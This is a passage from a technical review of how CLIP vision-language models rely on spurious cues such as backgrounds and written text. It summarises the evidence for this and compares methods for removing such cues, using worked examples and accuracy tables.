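Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues tested directly whether written text misleads CLIP more than a supervised model, in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) and a later version, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025). Both titles refer to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around it. The researchers count CLIP as unsupervised because nobody sorts its training images into classes.

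BiLRP divides the similarity between two image vectors among pairs of patches, one from each image. For two photographs of garbage trucks, BiLRP attributed CLIP's similarity partly to a logo with text in the lower left corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which were trained on images without captions, relied on the trucks themselves.

The team then fitted linear classifiers to the vectors from four ResNet-50 encoders. One task was to distinguish eight kinds of truck, first in the original test images and then in the same images with a logo inserted into each. The other was to distinguish 16 kinds of fish, first in all the test images and then only in those that showed people.

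| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

CLIP lost 4.5 points when every truck had a logo, while the supervised model lost 0.6. The percentages fit a test set of 400 trucks, in which case CLIP made 18 more errors and the supervised model made two more. When Kauffmann and colleagues disabled the parts of CLIP's encoder that respond most to text, its accuracy on trucks with the logo rose to 85.0%, which supports their explanation. On fish photographed with people, CLIP lost 2.7 points and the supervised model lost 2.0, so there is little sign that people in the picture mislead CLIP more than the supervised model.

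The truck classifiers used labels instead of class names, so CLIP's text encoder did not affect the result. CLIP's image encoder must therefore give extra weight to written text, and any classifier built on it can have the same problem. Ambiguous names, by contrast, cause problems only when CLIP classifies by name.

X-rays provide a less clear example. The researchers trained a COVID-19 classifier on vectors from PubMedCLIP, a CLIP model fine-tuned on captioned medical images. Its accuracy, with both classes weighted equally, was 88.6%. On images from the more varied of two sources, it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of only 25 negative cases. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP matched X-rays partly by the text printed on them. But all the positive training images came from the more varied source and 94% of the negative ones came from the other, so the classifier could also have learned to tell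 the sources apart. The researchers did not test a supervised encoder on the X-rays.

### Outlier features

Crabbé and colleagues looked for differences in the image vectors themselves. In many robust CLIP models, a few of the numbers in each vector are far larger than the rest. The researchers call these outlier features and detect them with kurtosis. For $N$ images with vectors $h^{(n)}$ of length $d$, it is

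$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i^{(n)}-\mu_n}{\sigma_n}\right)^4,$$

where $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in vector $n$. Numbers that follow a normal distribution give a value of about 3. A vector of 512 numbers in which one is large and all the others are equal gives 510.

Crabbé and colleagues found robust CLIP models with a kurtosis far above 3 for every encoder design they tested. Supervised ImageNet models had values near 3, as did CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions. By this measure, a CLIP model trained on a small set of photographs resembles a supervised classifier. The researchers suggest that large, varied training sets produce both the outlier features and the robustness.

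A model can be robust without outlier features. The ViT-L/14 version of CoCa, a related model trained on LAION-2B, had a kurtosis of 15.5 and 34 points of effective robustness. Fine-tuning it on ImageNet lowered the kurtosis to 4.6 but left 21 points of effective robustness. These robustness scores also don't isolate spurious cues, so outlier features are weak evidence of which cues a model uses.

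A second test in the same study addresses that question more directly by measuring which of 1,197 visual concepts, such as objects, materials and textures, can be detected reliably from a single direction in a model's vectors. Zero-shot CLIP models encoded more concepts than supervised ones. So did two of the three CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions, even though they were not robust, which suggests that captions can help a model encode more concepts without making it robust.

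The models still shared many concepts. For each of the four OpenAI encoders in this comparison, the largest group of concepts was the one shared by the zero-shot model, its fine-tuned version and a supervised model of the same design. This group ranged from 237 concepts for the ResNet-101 to 516 for the ViT-B/16. Only 77 to 105 concepts were unique to the zero-shot model.

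## Removing a known spurious cue from a trained CLIP model

A user who finds that CLIP relies on a spurious cue can weaken the cue's effect without training a new model. Some methods change CLIP's vectors or scores, some switch off features inside the image encoder, and others train the encoder a little further. On Waterbirds, most of these methods raise worst-group accuracy considerably, often without lowering average accuracy. The largest gains usually require labelled images, and nearly all the methods require the user to know what the cue is.

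### Cancelling the cue in the vectors

The simplest correction needs only a description of the cue in words. In *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023) turn phrases describing the cue, such as land and water backgrounds, into text vectors. They then remove those directions from the vectors for the class names. If the cue vectors are the columns of a matrix $A$, each class vector $z$ becomes $P_0z$, where

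$$P_0 = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top.$$

Suppose each vector had only two numbers, one for the type of bird and one for the amount of water in the background. Let "waterbird" be (0.8, 0.6), "landbird" be (−0.8, −0.6), and a photograph of a waterbird on land be (0.5, −0.87).

1. The photograph's similarity to "waterbird" is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.87 × 0.6 = −0.12. Its similarity to "landbird" is 0.12, so CLIP gets it wrong.
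2. If the cue vector is (0, 1), $P_0$ sets the second number to zero and leaves the first alone.
3. The class vectors become (0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0). The similarities are now 0.40 and −0.40, and CLIP answers "waterbird".

A real cue vector rarely isolates the cue this cleanly. If captions that mention water often mention waterbirds too, the cue vector might be (0.6, 0.8). The projection would then change "waterbird" to (0.22, −0.17), and CLIP would misclassify an image of a waterbird on water, (0.5, 0.87).

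Because cue vectors are imprecise, Chuang and colleagues add a calibration step. They take pairs of prompts that differ only in the cue, such as a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land, and adjust the projection matrix so that both prompts get nearly the same vector. For a ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.3% to 61.4% with the plain projection and to 68.8% with calibration. Average accuracy rose from 84.4% to 86.4% with the plain projection and to 84.5% with calibration. On CelebA, where gender is the cue for hair colour, the plain projection lowered worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 71.1%, while calibration raised it to 76.1% but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points.

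### Correcting the scores with labelled images

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) leave the vectors unchanged and correct the similarity scores in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*. Their method, DAT, works as follows:

1. Collect reference images for each group, such as waterbirds on land. For Waterbirds, the researchers used 56 per group, which is every waterbird on land in the training set.
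2. For a new image, find its ten nearest neighbours in each group's reference set. Calculate a number $D$ that is about 1 if the image lies as close to them as they do to one another, and larger if it lies further out.
3. Divide the similarity between the image and the group's description by $D^\lambda$, with $\lambda = 10$ for Waterbirds.

The large exponent gives the reference images a lot of influence. If $D$ is 1.1, the similarity shrinks by a factor of 2.6, which easily outweighs the small differences between CLIP's usual scores. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues call the method zero-shot because it doesn't change CLIP's weights, but in this setting it works much like a classifier that looks up the most similar labelled images.

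They also compared DAT with earlier corrections on the same ViT-L/14. TIE shifts the image vector along the cue's direction. The versions marked with an asterisk use CLIP to guess whether the cue is present.

| Correction | What the user supplies | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Class names | 31.9% | 83.7% |
| Calibrated projection | Cue in words | 58.9% | 86.3% |
| TIE* | Cue in words | 61.6% | 79.0% |
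| TIE | Cue in words, cue label for every test image | 78.8% | 84.1% |
| DAT* | Cue in words, images labelled by class | 79.8% | 87.9% |
| DAT | Cue in words, images labelled by class and cue | 83.3% | 89.6% |

Worst-group accuracy rises with the amount of labelling. Only TIE* lowers average accuracy, by almost 5 points. The benefit of DAT* also depends on how accurately CLIP predicts the groups. FMoW is a set of satellite images with 62 classes and five values of the cue. On this dataset, DAT raised worst-group accuracy from 18.1% to 27.8%, but DAT* reached only 18.6%.

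### Switching off features inside the encoder

A user can also look for the parts of the image encoder that carry the cue. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) does this without using any images. It analyses attention heads, which move information from the image patches into the vector for the whole image. It factorises each head's weight matrix as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $V$ are the directions in which the head can change the image vector, and the numbers on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ set the strength of each direction.

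1. The researchers split each of the 64 heads in the last four layers of a ViT-L/14 into 64 directions.
2. They describe each direction with a few phrases from a large list of concepts. The phrases' text vectors must add up to roughly that direction, and the phrases must be related to one another. One direction got "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter", for example.
3. A language model reads the phrases and picks the directions that concern backgrounds.
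4. The researchers set the strength of those directions to zero.

Removing selected directions raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 47.9% to 70.6%, and average accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7%. Removing the same number of directions at random lowered worst-group accuracy to 45.1%, so the choice of directions matters. Dividing heads into directions matters less, because switching off whole heads with an earlier method already gave 68.0%. The user has to name the cue but doesn't need group labels.

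In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) select features by their response to images. They train sparse autoencoders on each layer of a ViT-B/32 and treat feature $j$ as spurious if its average activation $f_j$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[f_j \mid \text{cue present}] > \mathbb{E}[f_j \mid \text{cue absent}] + \tau.$$

They set these features to zero and chose the threshold $\tau$ using each group's accuracy on validation images. The gains were small even though this method requires group labels. In the best layer, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 22.4% to 24.6%. A looser setting, which let accuracy in the other groups fall by up to 4%, raised it to 36.6%. Average accuracy rose by about 3 points in the stricter setting.

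Joseph and colleagues suggest that the encoder mixes backgrounds with other features as it processes the image. The selection rule may also be part of the problem. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of images with water backgrounds show waterbirds, compared with under 2% of images with land backgrounds. A feature that responded only to waterbirds would therefore be far more active on images with water backgrounds, and the rule would count it as spurious.

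The same approach did better against misleading text, such as the word "tiger" written across a photograph of something else. Here the researchers compared the same photographs with and without added words, so only the words differed. Switching off about 1% of the features raised accuracy by 4 to 25 points on three test sets and lowered it by 0.7 points on ordinary ImageNet images.

### Training the model a little further

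*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early fine-tuning method that begins with a search for cues. An object detector lists the objects in each image, and the researchers compare CLIP's accuracy on a class with and without each object. For instance, OpenAI's ResNet-50 CLIP was over 60 points less accurate on baby pacifiers when no baby was in the picture. A person then decides whether the cue is spurious, because some cues are reasonable (most people would accept yellow as a clue to a taxi).

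The researchers freeze both encoders and train only the final layers that map their outputs into the shared space. They add terms to CLIP's loss that pull together vectors of the same class and separate vectors that differ in the cue. The cue can come from a written description or from image labels. The table shows the results for a ViT-L/14 that takes slightly larger images.

| Training on Waterbirds | Worst group | Average |
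|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 88.5% |
| Ordinary supervised loss | 58.1% | 96.8% |
| Ordinary CLIP loss | 89.7% | 97.2% |
| Added terms, cue in words | 89.7% | 97.1% |
| Added terms, cue labels | 90.5% | 96.9% |

The added terms barely improved accuracy over CLIP's ordinary loss, but they made the model's heat maps overlap more with the bird. All the versions needed group labels for the validation images, because the researchers stopped training when worst-group accuracy on those images was highest. With a ResNet-50, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 44.9% to 77.5% but lowered average accuracy from 90.8% to between 83% and 85%.

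A more recent method does not need images labelled by cue. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) start from the observation that CLIP's vector for a picture is close to the sum of a vector for the object and one for the background. For a ViT-B/16, the cosine between the two averaged 0.82, compared with 0.72 for an ImageNet classifier. (This may exaggerate the difference, because CLIP's image vectors all point in broadly similar directions, which raises any cosine between them.)

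If the vectors do add up, averaging over many backgrounds should cancel what is particular to each. Zaazou and Thomas use this in two steps:

1. They cut out an object, paste it onto many random backgrounds and average the resulting vectors. The average keeps the object's vector plus a typical background that is the same for every object.
2. They retrain the image encoder so that the object's vector on any new background matches that average.

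The next table shows worst-group accuracy for a CLIP ViT-B/16. The last two columns show results for a linear classifier trained on Waterbirds images in which the background matches the bird 95% or 100% of the time.

| Encoder | Zero-shot | Classifier, 95% | Classifier, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.3% | 61.6% | 24.5% |
| Retrained on the same pictures with class labels | – | 82.7% | 71.4% |
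| Retrained to match the averages | 72.1% | 92.1% | 91.8% |

Average accuracy also rose, from 74.5% to 87.3% in the zero-shot test. Much of the improvement comes from the varied pictures, since training on them with ordinary labels also helps a great deal. The pictures suit this test unusually well, because their birds and backgrounds come from the same two collections as those in Waterbirds. But worst-group accuracy also rose by more than 10 points on real photographs of two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal.

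The user needs cut-out objects and must know that the background is the problem. Fifty objects worked nearly as well as 5,000 if each appeared on enough backgrounds. However, the retrained encoder becomes worse at recognising backgrounds. The method also cannot remove a cue that is part of the object, such as gender in a photograph of a face.

### Choosing a prompt without naming the cue

SAGE, the method of Ye and colleagues, needs no training, group labels or description of the cue. For each image, it tries 80 prompt templates and keeps the one with the largest difference between the highest and lowest class scores. Averaged over five models, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 36.7% to 44.9% and average accuracy from 84.1% to 88.9%.

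Part of this gain comes from abandoning a poor default prompt. A random template averaged 40.1% accuracy in the worst group. For the ViT-L/14, the default prompt scored 27.6%, a random template 39.6% and SAGE 47.8%. For the ResNet-50, SAGE did worse than a random template.

A large difference between CLIP's class scores doesn't mean that the higher-scoring class is correct. Suppose an image shows a waterbird on land. One template scores "waterbird" higher by 0.01, and another scores "landbird" higher by 0.03 because of the trees. SAGE would choose the second template and give the wrong answer.

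### How far the Waterbirds results carry over

The gains are hard to compare between papers because the reported accuracy before correction differs so much. For the uncorrected ViT-L/14, Ye and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 27.6%, Chuang and colleagues 45.3%, and Rubinstein and colleagues 83.6%. Differences in prompts can account for at least some of this variation. Gains also vary widely for the same correction. TIE* raised the ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy by 30 points in tests by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, but by only 11.5 points in those by Ye and colleagues.

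Waterbirds is also easy to correct for because it has one cue with two values, both easy to put into words, and the cue occupies a separate part of the image. Results on CelebA are less consistent. DAT raised worst-group accuracy by almost 12 points for the ViT-L/14 but slightly lowered it for the ViT-B/32. Someone using CLIP on a hospital's X-rays may not know which markings mislead the model, or may not find words for them that its text encoder represents well.

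### When removing one cue exposes another

Real images often contain several cues. In experiments on UrbanCars and ImageNet, Li and colleagues found that methods that reduced a model's reliance on one cue increased its reliance on others, a problem they named the Whac-A-Mole dilemma.

*Peel, Don't Whack* shows that accuracy can fall in this way even if the model gives the remaining cue no extra weight. Suppose a model adds up evidence from the bird (2), the background (3) and a watermark (2.5), subtracting any cue that points to the wrong class. It answers correctly if the total is positive.

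| Misleading cues | Total before | Total with background removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Background only | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Watermark only | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Both | −3.5 | −0.5 |

The lowest total improves, but the model now misclassifies photographs in which only the watermark misleads, because the correction removed the background cue that had been offsetting the watermark. The same should happen in a frozen CLIP model after a projection, since the argument doesn't depend on how the user removes the cue.

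The paper tested this with a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds-style pictures, some with a watermark. Varying the backgrounds in training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Varying the watermark instead lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with varied backgrounds, and to 98.2% with both cues varied. Accuracy changed in the same directions for a CLIP ViT-B/16.

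Li and colleagues proposed Last Layer Ensemble, a method to reduce reliance on several cues at once. Unknown cues are harder to address. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, warns that standard tests check only whether a model avoids known cues, and that removing those cues can make the model rely on others.

Several cues together can also make each one harder to detect. In another experiment, *Peel, Don't Whack* trained a network to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight artificial cues. Changing one cue rarely changed the answer, because the other seven outweighed it. A search for cues that changed the answer found none in three of five runs, but measuring how far the score moved revealed all eight.
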